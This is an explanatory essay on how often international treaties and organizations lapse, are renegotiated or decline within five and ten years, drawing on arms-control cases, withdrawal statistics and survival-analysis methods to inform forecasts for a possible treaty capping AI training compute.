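# How often international agreements lapse or decline within five and ten years, and what that implies for an AI treaty

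## What it means for an agreement to lapse, be renegotiated or decline

International agreements are joint commitments by states. Some are treaties, which bind the states that join them under international law; others are declarations or understandings that depend on political will alone. Agreements of both kinds end, change and fall into disuse, and scholars have counted how often. Those counts could help anyone proposing or forecasting a treaty on artificial intelligence (AI) to estimate how long it would last. For example, if the United States, China and other major states signed a treaty limiting the computing power anyone may use to train an AI system, the counts could inform an estimate of how likely it is that, five or ten years later, the treaty would no longer bind them, or would remain legally binding but no longer work.

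No such treaty exists. By late 2026, the two leading AI powers had agreed only to much lighter measures. In September they settled on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for reporting AI incidents. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) classes these as confidence-building measures, without verification or enforcement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC in November that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks mentioned this. Neither agreement is a treaty, and the second has no public text, so no one could date its end.

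A forecast usually starts from a base rate, the share of past cases of a given kind in which an outcome occurred within a stated time. If 30 of 100 washing machines of the same make broke down within ten years, the base rate is 30%. Those 100 machines are the reference class, the set of past cases used to calculate the rate. A new machine of that make can also belong to other reference classes, such as all machines at its price or all machines in homes with hard water, and each class has its own rate. The outcome is harder to define for treaties than for washing machines, because a treaty can legally end in several ways and can also stop working without ending.

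### How a treaty ends in law

The rules come from the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which has 119 parties. The International Trade Centre's LegaCarta page on the Convention describes it as a codification of customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined the Convention. But Helfer (2012), in *Terminating Treaties*, treats it as an open question whether the default rules on exit are customary law.

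Under Article 54 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty ordinarily ends, or a party leaves it, as the treaty's text provides, or at any time if all the parties consent. The text may set a fixed term or let a party withdraw by formal notice, also called denunciation. A government that stops performing without following the text legally remains a party and may be in breach.

If a treaty has no exit clause, Article 56 presumes that a party may not withdraw unless there is evidence that the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies such a right. A party that may withdraw must still give twelve months' notice. Helfer traces the vague test of a treaty's "nature" to a disagreement in the International Law Commission, the UN body that prepared the draft. One of its members, Humphrey Waldock, had proposed two lists, one of treaties that a state may leave and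 one of treaties that continue indefinitely. He put treaties for technical cooperation, including scientific matters, on the first list and disarmament treaties on the second. The drafters disagreed about the lists and settled on the treaty's "nature" instead. An AI treaty without an exit clause could plausibly go on either list, depending on whether one reads it as cooperation on a technology or as a kind of disarmament.

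The presumption applied in 1997, when North Korea tried to leave the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a human-rights treaty with no exit clause. The UN Human Rights Committee concluded that the covenant did not permit withdrawal. The UN Secretary-General reached the same result under Article 54, reasoning that North Korea needed the consent of every other party. Denmark, for one, declared that it did not consent. In 2000 North Korea submitted a long-overdue report under the covenant, apparently accepting that it was still a party. A count of exits would therefore leave out this case, even though North Korea sent a notice of withdrawal.

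A later treaty can also end an earlier one. Under Article 59, this happens when all the parties to the earlier treaty conclude a new one on the same subject, and either they intend the new treaty to govern the matter or its terms are so different that the two treaties cannot be applied at the same time.

A breach does not end a treaty by itself. Article 60 defines a material breach as repudiating the treaty or violating a provision essential to its purpose. In a two-party treaty, such a breach gives the other side the right to terminate or suspend. In a treaty with more parties, the others can terminate only if they are unanimous. A single state may still suspend its own performance if the treaty is one where a material breach by one party radically changes the position of all the rest. A cap on AI training would probably qualify if each state signed it on the understanding that nobody would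 race ahead while the others held back.

Article 62 covers a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms the obligations still to be performed. A state cannot invoke the article if its own breach caused the change. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, applies the article to a case in which a state outside the treaty gains a realistic chance of developing more advanced AI than the members have. This would upset the bargain, but negotiators would very likely foresee it, and Finke's own recommendation on withdrawal starts from a similar scenario. Because Article 62 excludes changes the parties foresaw, an ordinary withdrawal clause looks like a safer way to provide for this case.

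A single withdrawal ends a two-party treaty, but when a treaty has more parties, the remaining ones still have obligations to one another. Under Article 55, such a treaty normally survives even if membership falls below the number it needed to enter into force (become binding). Helfer gives two exceptions. The Convention on the Political Rights of Women ends if fewer than six parties remain. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty cannot enter into force without certain states, and it would presumably end if one of them withdrew after it had done so.

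The survival of a multilateral treaty can be a poor guide to its worth. Finke imagines an AI treaty between China and the members of NATO. If China withdrew, the treaty would remain in force among the NATO members, who would then be limiting only themselves.

### Lapse, renegotiation and decline

A forecaster therefore needs categories that follow the practical question as well as the legal one.

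| Term | Meaning | Is the treaty still in force? |
|---|---|---|
| Lapse | The agreement stops binding its main parties and no successor is in force | Not between the main parties |
| Expiry | The fixed term runs out without extension | No |
| Withdrawal | One party leaves by formal notice | Two-party treaty: no. Many-party treaty: usually yes |
| Suspension | A party stops performing its obligations | Yes |
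| Renegotiation | The parties amend or extend the agreement, or replace it with a successor | Yes, or its successor is |
| Decline | Compliance, participation or verification has fallen by a stated measure | Yes |

An agreement can lapse through expiry, withdrawal or abandonment. Abandonment is the hardest to date, since a treaty can fall out of use without any government giving notice. Counting lapses also requires a definition of "main parties". In Finke's hypothetical treaty, China's exit is a lapse if China is a main party, but only a withdrawal otherwise.

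A lapse is not always a failure, since some treaties end because the parties have done everything they promised. Finke distinguishes an exit after the treaty has achieved its purpose from an exit by a signatory that wants to leave regardless. Finke also envisages an AI treaty designed to loosen over time, with the cap on computing power rising in steps as the parties meet agreed conditions. If all went well, the cap would eventually be too high to have any effect. Simply counting the treaties that ended would not distinguish that outcome from a collapse.

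Renegotiation is even harder to interpret from a list of dates, because the new terms may be more demanding than the old ones. Ratifying some International Labour Organization conventions automatically ends a state's membership of an older convention on the same subject. The state has formally left a treaty, but in substance it has updated its commitment. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty entered into force in 1970 for twenty-five years, and in 1995 its parties extended it indefinitely without changing what it prohibits.

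The replacement of START I can count as either a lapse or a renegotiation, depending on how long a gap between treaties the definition allows. START I, a 1991 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union on long-range nuclear weapons, expired in 2009. In 2010 the United States and Russia signed a replacement, New START, with deeper cuts than earlier agreements had required, as *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023) recounts. New START didn't enter into force until 2011, which left more than a year with no successor in force. On a strict reading, START I therefore lapsed. If the definition allows a gap of two years, START I was successfully renegotiated and strengthened. Both readings are reasonable, but a count has to apply the same one to every treaty.

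Measuring decline requires a marker that outsiders can observe and date, such as missed reports, halted inspections, a suspension, unpaid dues or an official finding of violation. New START went through most of these while it was still in force. In March 2020 the United States and Russia agreed to pause inspections because of the COVID-19 pandemic. In August 2022, when the United States asked to resume them, Russia declared all its facilities temporarily exempt. That November Russia called off a meeting of the commission that oversaw the treaty. The US State Department reported in January 2023 that Russia was not in compliance, and on 21 February President Putin announced a suspension. Russia then failed to provide the data due in March, and the United States withheld its own in response. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

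Whether New START declined within ten years depends on what counts as decline. Inspections stopped about nine years after the treaty entered into force, but the suspension came after twelve. The halt in inspections is the more doubtful marker, because a pause that both sides wanted during a pandemic is weak evidence that either had lost interest in the treaty.

The legality of the suspension was disputed. Russia accused the United States of a material breach and cited a fundamental change of circumstances, the grounds in Articles 60 and 62. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia Concerning the Expiration* (2026) repeated both complaints in substance. New START had no clause that allowed a suspension, as Arms Control Today's *World Faults Russia's New START Suspension* (2023) notes, and the State Department called the move invalid and said Russia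 was still bound. But Putin had stressed that Russia was not withdrawing, so the two governments agreed that the treaty still existed. The 2023 suspension therefore counts as a decline, and the treaty's lapse dates from 2026.

The decline was mainly in verification. Russia said it would keep to the treaty's numerical limits, but its last declaration was for September 2022, which gave 1,549 deployed warheads against a limit of 1,550. Less verification leaves less evidence for judging compliance, so a careful record needs an "unknown" category as well as "complied" and "violated".

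It can also be unclear whether a state has withdrawn or has only stopped paying its dues. In the 1950s the Soviet Union and several of its allies announced that they were leaving the World Health Organization, whose constitution had no exit clause. They later returned and paid part of the dues for the missing years. A historian could record those years as withdrawals followed by new memberships or as a long period of arrears, but Helfer reports that the states accepted that their absence had been a temporary break in participation.

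### What to count, from when, and in what unit

Every rate depends on which outcome is counted, the date from which time is measured, and whether the unit is the treaty or each state's membership of it. A hypothetical treaty shows how much these choices can change the rate. Ten states sign a treaty on orbital debris in January 2000, and it enters into force in January 2003. Inspections stop in January 2006, two of the smaller members withdraw in January 2007, and the treaty expires in January 2012 without a replacement.

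| Outcome and unit | Within 5 years of signature | Within 5 years of entry into force | Within 10 years of signature | Within 10 years of entry into force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lapse, per treaty | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Decline (halted inspections), per treaty | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Withdrawal, per membership | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

This treaty had not lapsed ten years after signature, but it was in decline within five years of taking effect, so a supporter and a critic could each support their view with a true statement.

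The starting date also determines which treaties are counted. States adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, and it had still not entered into force when Helfer wrote in 2012. A rate measured from entry into force excludes such treaties, so it tends to look more favorable and does not reflect a common worry about ambitious agreements, that they may never take effect. A question that begins "if major states signed an AI treaty" covers the period from signature, so the relevant rate is one measured from signature.

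*Exiting Treaties* (Helfer, 2005) measured withdrawals against both the number of ratifications and the number of treaties. It excluded two-party treaties, partly because a single notice ends the whole agreement. Counting withdrawals per ratification is suitable for studying how often governments leave treaties. It is less useful for an AI treaty, because it gives the exit of a state with no large data centres the same weight as the exit of the United States.

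## How a five-year and a ten-year rate is calculated

Between 1972 and 2010 the United States signed ten main agreements on nuclear weapons with the Soviet Union and, after 1991, with Russia. Ten agreements can be counted by hand, but counting them raises most of the same problems as counting thousands. Two of them never entered into force, two took more than fourteen years to do so, and one was replaced by a later agreement.

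| Agreement | What it did | Signed | Entered into force | How and when it ended | Years in force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I Interim Agreement | Froze the number of long-range missile launchers | 26 May 1972 | 3 Oct 1972 | Five-year term expired, 3 Oct 1977 | 5.0 |
| ABM Treaty | Limited defences against ballistic missiles | 26 May 1972 | 3 Oct 1972 | US withdrawal, 13 June 2002 | 29.7 |
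| Threshold Test Ban Treaty | Capped underground weapon tests at 150 kilotons | 3 July 1974 | 11 Dec 1990 | Still in force on 1 Jan 2023 | 32 or more |
| Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty | Extended the cap to explosions outside weapon test sites | 28 May 1976 | 11 Dec 1990 | Still in force on 1 Jan 2023 | 32 or more |
| SALT II | Set equal limits on missile launchers and heavy bombers | 18 June 1979 | Never | Abandoned; informal observance until May 1986 | None |
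| INF Treaty | Eliminated ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | 8 Dec 1987 | 1 June 1988 | US withdrawal, 2 Aug 2019 | 31.2 |
| START I | Limited each side to 6,000 warheads under its counting rules | 31 July 1991 | 5 Dec 1994 | Term expired, 5 Dec 2009 | 15.0 |
| START II | Would have cut warheads to between 3,000 and 3,500 | 3 Jan 1993 | Never | Russia renounced it, 14 June 2002 | None |
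| SORT | Cut deployed warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 | 24 May 2002 | 1 June 2003 | New START replaced it, 5 Feb 2011 | 7.7 |
| New START | Limited deployed warheads to 1,550 | 8 Apr 2010 | 5 Feb 2011 | Extended term expired, 5 Feb 2026 | 15.0 |

Most of these dates appear both in the Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2023), a catalogue for the US Congress, and in *Annex A. Arms control and disarmament agreements* (2023), from the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). SIPRI leaves out the Interim Agreement and SALT II, but the Arms Control Association, a Washington advocacy group, gives exact dates for both. The disagreements between sources are small. The catalogue's appendix says New START was signed on 10 April 2010, while its main text and SIPRI give 8 April.

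The catalogue's wording needs more careful reading than its dates. It lists SORT as having "lapsed" in 2011, but New START replaced it the same day with a lower limit on warheads. Classifying endings by searching for that word would count a renegotiation as a lapse.

Both catalogues predate the end of New START on 5 February 2026 (Kyiv Independent, *New START expires, frees US, Russia from decades of nuclear arms restrictions*, 2026). Wan, Tefera and colleagues saw no successor in sight (*What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, 2026). Half a year after the expiry, the United States was still declining to discuss Russia's offer to keep the treaty's limits, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026).

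### The same ten agreements, counted differently

The rates below are calculated from these dates, and no source publishes them in this form. Counting from entry into force, eight agreements qualify. The Interim Agreement ended on its fifth anniversary, so the five-year rate is 1 of 8, or 12.5%. SORT ended after 7.7 years, so the ten-year rate is 2 of 8, or 25%. The other six lasted at least fifteen years.

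If the clock starts at signature, all ten agreements qualify, and none had ended by year five. The Interim Agreement no longer counts as ending within five years, because the two governments signed it four months before it took effect and it ended 5.4 years after signature. By year ten, four had ended: the Interim Agreement, SALT II, SORT and START II. Starting the clock at signature therefore lowers the five-year rate from 12.5% to zero and raises the ten-year rate from 25% to 40%.

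Someone proposing a treaty may want to know whether it will be in force on a given date, which neither count measures. Ten years after signature, for example, the Threshold Test Ban Treaty had not ended, but it had not yet entered into force. Four of the ten agreements were not in force on the fifth anniversary of their signature, and six were not in force on the tenth.

| What is counted | Year five | Year ten |
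|---|---|---|
| Ended, clock starting at entry into force | 1 of 8 (12.5%) | 2 of 8 (25%) |
| Ended or abandoned, clock starting at signature | 0 of 10 (0%) | 4 of 10 (40%) |
| Not in force on the anniversary of signature | 4 of 10 (40%) | 6 of 10 (60%) |

With eight cases, reclassifying one treaty changes the rate by 12.5 percentage points. The Interim Agreement is the most likely to be reclassified. In September 1977, days before it was due to expire, the United States announced that it would keep honouring the agreement during the SALT II talks if the Soviet Union did the same. The Soviet Union made a similar announcement two days later, according to *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks Treaty (SALT I)* by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US non-profit organization. The agreement then expired as a legal obligation, but both governments were still politically committed to its limits.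 The five-year rate falls to 0 of 8 if political commitments count, or if "within five years" excludes the fifth anniversary itself.

The ten-year rate is less sensitive to this choice. According to the Congressional Research Service, the two governments agreed to observe the Interim Agreement until they had completed SALT II. They signed SALT II in June 1979, less than seven years after the Interim Agreement took effect, so the ten-year count would still be 2 of 8.

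SALT II has at least three possible end dates. President Carter withdrew it from Senate consideration shortly after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979. It would have expired at the end of 1985, according to the Russian news agency TASS. Both governments said they would keep to its terms without ratifying it, but President Reagan disowned that policy in May 1986. The five-year rate from signature is 1 of 10 using Carter's date and 0 of 10 using either later date. The ten-year rate is the same for all three dates.

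Treaties that cause no trouble are also easy to overlook. *U.S.-Russia Nuclear Arms Control* calls New START the last bilateral nuclear arms control treaty, although SIPRI listed the two treaties on nuclear explosions as in force in 2023. Someone listing treaties from memory might omit both, which would make the ten-year rate from entry into force 2 of 6, or 33%.

### How much eight treaties can tell a forecaster

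Two of the eight agreements ended within ten years. That count has no margin of error, because the eight are all the agreements in the set that entered into force, but using it to forecast what will happen to another treaty introduces uncertainty. The usual way to measure this uncertainty is to assume that every treaty of this kind has the same chance, *p*, of ending within ten years, independently of the others, and then find which values of *p* could plausibly have produced two endings in eight.

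Eight treaties would produce two or more endings only 2.5% of the time if *p* were about 3%, and two or fewer only 2.5% of the time if *p* were about 65%. The range between those values is called a 95% confidence interval. It is wide enough that the record is compatible with treaties that almost never end within ten years and with treaties that usually do. For the 4 of 10 counted from signature, the interval is about 12% to 74%. Neither interval accounts for uncertainty about which clock to use or how to handle borderline cases.

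A forecaster who needs a single number can use Laplace's rule. If *k* of *n* past cases ended, the estimated chance that the next one will end is (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2). If 2 of 8 ended, the estimate is 3/10, or 30%. If 0 of 10 ended within five years of signature, the estimate is 1/12, or about 8%, which is more sensible than concluding that a treaty cannot end in that time.

The formula follows from assuming, before looking at any cases, that every value of *p* from 0 to 1 is equally likely. This has the same effect as adding one imaginary treaty that ended and one that survived. The two imaginary cases hardly matter when there are 800 real ones, where 200 endings would give 25.1% instead of 25%, but they make up a fifth of the evidence when there are only eight. They also pull every estimate towards 50%, so someone who already had good reason to think that most treaties survive their first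 decade could fairly object.

Counts of zero need particular care. None of the eight treaties ended through withdrawal in its first ten years. The United States did leave the ABM and INF treaties, but only after about thirty years in each case. To find how high the ten-year withdrawal rate could be in spite of this clean record, take the chance that one treaty avoids withdrawal, 1 − *p*, and raise it to the eighth power. Setting the result equal to 5% gives

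*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/8) ≈ 0.31.

Even if 31% of such treaties ended through withdrawal within ten years, a set of eight would show no withdrawals about one time in twenty. Laplace's rule gives 10% for the same record. For larger sets, the bound is approximately 3/*n*. This gives 3% for 100 treaties without a withdrawal, almost the same as the exact bound, but 37.5% for eight, which is too high.

### Agreements that have not ended yet

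All eight nuclear treaties entered into force at least ten years ago, so we know whether each one lasted ten years. Larger sets usually include younger agreements. If a treaty took effect four years ago and is still in force, nobody knows yet whether it will last ten. Statisticians call such a case censored, because observation stopped before the outcome was known.

Censoring can also result from a study's design. *Surviving a Civil War* (Whetten 2018) analysed 79 peace agreements between governments and rebels, following each for at most five years. It treated agreements still holding after five years as censored, and also called them successful. We can calculate a five-year rate directly from such data, since every agreement was followed until it collapsed or reached five years. A ten-year rate would require longer follow-up, because the data don't distinguish an agreement that collapsed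 in its sixth year from one that held for decades.

The Kaplan-Meier estimate is the standard method for handling censored cases. Suppose we want to use five fisheries agreements to estimate the share of such agreements that end within ten years. Two have ended, after three and six years. The other three are still in force, at ages four, eight and twelve.

Counting every agreement that hasn't ended as a survivor puts the share that end within ten years at 2 of 5, or 40%. This is too low if the four-year-old or the eight-year-old agreement ends before its tenth anniversary. Leaving out those two as too young gives 2 of 3, or 67%. This is probably too high, because it discards the years they have already survived while keeping the agreements that ended young.

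The Kaplan-Meier method uses each agreement for as long as there is information about it. Each time an agreement ends, the method calculates the fraction of agreements then under observation that survived, and it multiplies these fractions together.

| Age at which an agreement ended | Under observation just before | Fraction that survived | Estimated share still in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 5 | 4/5 | 80% |
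| 6 years | 3 | 2/3 | 80% × 2/3 = 53% |

Only three agreements remain at year six because one ended at year three and another is only four years old. No more agreements end before year ten, so the estimated share that ends within ten years is 47%.

For the nuclear treaties, the method gives the same results as simple division until the first censored case. The estimated share still in force is 87.5% after five years, 75% after ten and 50% after fifteen. It falls again when the ABM and INF treaties end, reaching 25% after 31.2 years. The estimate stops at 32 years, the age of the two treaties on nuclear explosions when SIPRI recorded them as in force.

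The method assumes that censored agreements have the same prospects as those observed for longer. This can easily be false for treaties. If governments have recently been signing weaker agreements, or signing them in a more hostile period, the newer agreements may end sooner after signing than the older ones did, and no calculation based only on the older ones would reveal this.

### When a treaty can end in more than one way

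The ten-year rate of 25% counts both the Interim Agreement, which lapsed, and SORT, which New START replaced. Counting only lapses gives 1 of 8, or 12.5%, which is the relevant rate for anyone worried that an AI treaty will end and leave its parties with no agreement in force.

Lapse and replacement are competing risks, meaning that one rules out the other. After New START replaced SORT in 2011, SORT could no longer lapse. Separating the two is simple when every treaty has been observed for the whole period. Fifteen years after entry into force, three of the eight treaties (37.5%) had lapsed, one (12.5%) had been replaced, and four (50%) were still in force. The three that lapsed were the Interim Agreement, START I and New START.

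A common mistake is to estimate the lapse rate with the Kaplan-Meier method and treat the replaced treaty, SORT, as censored. This assumes that SORT could still have lapsed after it was replaced and that observers had only lost track of it. Seven of eight treaties survived the first lapse, at year five. With SORT removed, four of the remaining six survived the two lapses at year fifteen. Multiplying 7/8 by 4/6 gives a survival rate of 58%, and so a lapse rate of 42% instead of the correct 37.5%. Treating the lapsed treaties as censored when estimating the replacement rate gives 1 of 7, or 14%. Together the two estimates imply that 56% of the treaties had ended, when only half had. The correct method, called cumulative incidence, accounts for both endings at once, so the shares of treaties that lapsed, were replaced or remained in force always add up to 100%.

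These shares use the strict reading of how START I ended. If a successor can enter into force up to two years after the old treaty ends, START I moves to the replacement column. New START then can't be placed in either column yet, because the United States and Russia would have until February 2028 to bring a successor into force.

### Converting a ten-year rate into a five-year rate

Forecasters often have a rate for one period and need one for another. The simplest approach is to assume a constant hazard, which means that a treaty still in force has the same chance of ending in every year. If 25% of treaties end within ten years, 75% survive. Under this assumption, the share that survives five years is the square root of 0.75, or about 87%, so the five-year rate is about 13%. About 2.8% of the remaining treaties end each year.

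Halving the ten-year rate would have given almost the same five-year rate, but only because the ten-year rate is low. If 80% of a class of agreements ended within ten years, the five-year rate under a constant hazard would be 55%, while halving would give 40%. More agreements end in the first five years than in the second because fewer are still in force when the second five years begin.

The five-year rate of 13% is close to the 12.5% observed in the nuclear set only by coincidence, as a day-by-day comparison shows.

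| Time since entry into force | Share ended under a constant hazard | Share that had actually ended |
|---|---|---|
| Day before the fifth anniversary | 13% | 0 of 8 (0%) |
| Fifth anniversary | 13% | 1 of 8 (12.5%) |
| Tenth anniversary | 25% | 2 of 8 (25%) |
| Day before the fifteenth anniversary | 35% | 2 of 8 (25%) |
| Fifteenth anniversary | 35% | 4 of 8 (50%) |

Three of the four endings in the first fifteen years came exactly on an anniversary, because the treaties had fixed terms. The hazard was close to zero for years at a time and then very high on a single day. START I allowed successive five-year extensions, and New START had an initial ten-year term with one possible five-year extension.

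New START was due to expire on 5 February 2021, its tenth anniversary, and the United States and Russia extended it two days before. If they had missed that deadline, the ten-year rate would have been 3 of 8, or 37.5%, and the five-year rate would not have changed.

For a new treaty with a fixed term, the text is therefore a better starting point than an annual hazard. If an AI treaty has a ten-year term and the only serious danger is a 25% chance that the parties fail to renew it, the chance that it ends within five years is close to zero, and the constant-hazard figure of 13% is far too high. With a five-year term and a 25% chance of failure at each renewal, the five-year rate would be 25% and the ten-year rate about 44%. A constant hazard is more reasonable for a treaty of unlimited duration that a party may leave at any time, although even then the danger may rise after an election or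 a technical breakthrough.

### Endings that share a cause

The confidence intervals and bounds above all assume that the treaties are independent, meaning that the end of one does not change the probability that another will end. This is untrue of agreements between the same two governments. The US withdrawal from the ABM Treaty took effect on 13 June 2002, and the next day Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II. President Putin had promised the Russian parliament that response two years earlier. A count treats these as two separate endings, although one decision led to both.

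Some agreements also depend on one another by design. New START's entry into force ended SORT. The Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty took effect on the same day as the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, and neither party can terminate the first while the second is in force. Counting these two treaties as independent survivals overstates the evidence that such treaties last. Treating them as one case leaves seven cases and raises the upper bound on the ten-year withdrawal rate from 31% to 35%.

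Treaties whose outcomes share causes provide less evidence than the same number of independent treaties. A standard formula treats a set of *n* treaties as worth about *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent cases, where *r* is the correlation between the outcomes of any two. Eight treaties with a fairly modest correlation of 0.2 are worth about 3.3 cases. The 0.2 is an illustration, since eight treaties are too few to measure the correlation. If one of three independent cases ended, the 95% interval for the rate would run from about 1% to 91%. More agreements between Washington and Moscow would help less than their number suggests, because they would be exposed to the same quarrels. Agreements among other states, on other subjects, would supply more independent evidence, but they may also resemble an AI treaty less.

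## What counts of thousands of treaties and organizations show

Larger counts cover thousands of agreements among most of the world's states, so they depend much less on relations between Washington and Moscow. But scholars can count only what governments report or outsiders can see, usually withdrawal notices and the closing of organizations. Neither is the same as a treaty lapsing, so these counts give forecasters only indirect evidence of how often treaties lapse.

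### How often states withdraw from treaties

*Exiting Treaties* (Helfer, 2005) was the first attempt at a comprehensive count of treaty withdrawals, which most legal scholars had assumed were very rare. Helfer found 1,547 notices that states gave between 1945 and 2004 to leave multilateral treaties opened for signature since 1900. Over the same period, states deposited 32,021 ratifications, the formal acts by which they join treaties. That is 4.8 withdrawals for every 100 ratifications.

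Helfer also divided the number of withdrawals in each five-year period by the number of ratifications registered by the end of that period. In ten of the twelve periods, the result was between 0.5% and 1.3%. Roughly speaking, a state that belonged to a multilateral treaty had a 1% chance of withdrawing in any five-year period.

The count excludes two-party treaties, from which the United Nations has recorded many more withdrawals, and treaties without an exit clause, such as the covenant that North Korea tried to leave. It also excludes notices that a government cancelled before they took effect. The United States, for example, once gave notice that it would leave the Warsaw Convention, which governs airlines' liability, but cancelled the notice after getting the changes it wanted. Someone studying how often treaties come under serious threat would want to include that episode.

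Of 5,416 multilateral treaties concluded after 1945, 191 (3.5%) had at least one state withdraw. A treaty counts among the 191 even if only one small member left. Helfer infers from the large number of withdrawal notices that withdrawals are concentrated in a few treaties that turned out badly for many of their members.

The share is much higher for old treaties. At least one state had withdrawn from 37 (14%) of the 265 treaties concluded between 1945 and 1949. States had had more than fifty years to withdraw from these treaties, which explains at least part of the difference. Helfer also suggests that treaties may have a "shelf life", with states leaving them once they are out of date.

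The treaties concluded between 1995 and 2004 give the closest estimate of a ten-year withdrawal rate in these data. On a rough reading of Helfer's chart, states had withdrawn from three of them by the end of 2004, which is between 0.25% and 0.5% of the group. The true ten-year rate must be at least as high, because these treaties had been observed for at most ten years, and for about five on average. Some treaties also forbid withdrawal during their first few years, so their members could not yet have left.

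Even so, the figure is surprisingly low. If first withdrawals from the treaties of 1945–1949 had come at a constant rate, the 14% would imply that about 1.3% of those treaties had lost a member within five years and 2.6% within ten. The younger group is well below 1.3% after an average of five years. Newer treaties may be better at keeping their members, but the gap also fits Helfer's idea that withdrawals tend to come late in a treaty's life. If Helfer is right, assuming a constant rate overstates the risk of an early withdrawal.

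### Why two counts of withdrawals differ sixfold

For *Damaged Relations*, Schmidt used a script to collect the actions recorded in the UN's treaty register, and analysed those from 1945 to 2010. The dataset has 2,579 multilateral treaties, 74,255 ratifications and 1,430 withdrawals. Schmidt separated out the 572 unilateral exits, in which a state left while other parties remained bound. Of these, 222 were the first from their treaty.

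The other 858 withdrawals, 60% of the total, were mostly cooperative. Some were automatic exits from older labour conventions. For example, a state that ratifies the convention on the minimum working age automatically leaves nine earlier ones. Greece withdrew from several economic agreements in 1981 because it was joining the European Economic Community, which was already a party to them. Schmidt also excludes treaties that all the parties ended together and cases where a state ceased to exist.

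| | Helfer, 1945–2004 | Schmidt, 1945–2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawals | 1,547 | 1,430, of which 572 unilateral |
| Ratifications | 32,021 | 74,255 |
| Withdrawals per 100 ratifications | 4.8 | 1.9, or 0.8 if only unilateral exits count |
| Treaties | 5,416 | 2,579 |
| Treaties that at least one state left | 191 (3.5%) | 349 (13.5%), or 222 (8.6%) if only unilateral exits count |

Neither Helfer nor Schmidt publishes rates per 100 ratifications, so these are calculated by dividing each one's count of withdrawals by his count of ratifications. Helfer's rate is about six times Schmidt's rate for unilateral exits. Schmidt's narrower definition of withdrawal accounts for a factor of 2.5, and including all 1,430 withdrawals still leaves a gap of another factor of 2.5. Most of that remaining gap comes from the ratification counts, since the two found similar numbers of withdrawals. Schmidt counts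 every act that brings a state into a treaty, including accession (joining a treaty without having signed it) and succession (a new state taking over an old one's commitments), as well as acts that accept amendments. Helfer doesn't define "ratification". If he left out these other acts, that would explain much of the remaining gap.

Schmidt's rate per treaty is 8.6%, higher than Helfer's 3.5%. They count similar numbers of treaties that a member left unilaterally (222 and 191), but Helfer divides by more than twice as many treaties. The UN register lists thousands of multilateral treaties without recording any action by a state, and most of these are amendments or treaties closed to new members. Schmidt includes a treaty only if the register shows at least one ratification. Helfer's larger total probably includes many treaties with no recorded action, which would count as treaties that nobody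 had left. If that is right, 8.6% is the better estimate of how often a multilateral treaty had lost a member through unilateral exit.

Exit rates also vary by subject. The table shows the number of first unilateral exits in each field divided by the number of treaties in that field. Some treaties belong to more than one field.

| Field | First unilateral exits | Treaties | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
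| Human rights | 77 | 396 | 19% |
| Economics | 121 | 1,049 | 12% |
| Environment | 39 | 454 | 9% |
| Security | 9 | 244 | 4% |

The low rate for security is limited evidence that an AI treaty with military importance would last. Schmidt's security category covers narcotics, terrorism and the laws of war as well as arms control. It includes only multilateral treaties, so the US withdrawals from the ABM and INF treaties are missing.

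Schmidt mainly tested whether leaving a treaty has negative consequences. For each first unilateral exit, he tracked how often other states joined treaties to which the leaving state already belonged, and compared the remaining members of the abandoned treaty with similar states that had never been members. Over the seven years from the exit, the remaining members joined 7.9% fewer such treaties than the comparison group. For a typical treaty with 25 members, this means about 29 fewer ratifications than the expected 368.

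The members' behaviour had not begun to diverge before the withdrawal, which is evidence against the idea that relations had already worsened. Schmidt acknowledges that unobserved differences could still bias the result, for instance if the treaty mattered more to some members than to others. If the estimate is right, the loss might deter a government from leaving a treaty it found mildly inconvenient. It seems too small to keep a government in an AI treaty that it believed was denying it a decisive military advantage.

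### How often international organizations die

The best long record of how often entire arrangements end, as opposed to how often members withdraw, covers intergovernmental organizations. These hold meetings and have budgets, so outsiders can usually tell when they have stopped working. *Death of international organizations* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2018) traced 561 of them, founded between 1815 and 2005. Each had at least three member states and a permanent headquarters or secretariat, and none was created by another organization. By 2015, 218 of the 561 (39%) no longer existed.

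| What had happened by 2015 | Organizations | Share of 561 |
|---|---|---|
| A successor replaced it | 61 | 11% |
| Its members dissolved it | 58 | 10% |
| It fell out of use | 48 | 9% |
| It merged with another or joined a larger one | 40 | 7% |
| Its founding treaty expired | 4 | 1% |
| It ended in an unknown way | 6 | 1% |
| It still existed | 343 | 61% |

The categories of death add up to 217, one fewer than her total. Nearly half of the organizations that died passed their work to a successor or became part of another body, as when the United Nations replaced the League of Nations. Only 110, or 20% of the 561, are known to have ended by dissolution, disuse or expiry, which is closer to what lapse means for a treaty. Using a similar definition, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas counted 130 deaths among 532 organizations, or 24%, in *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*

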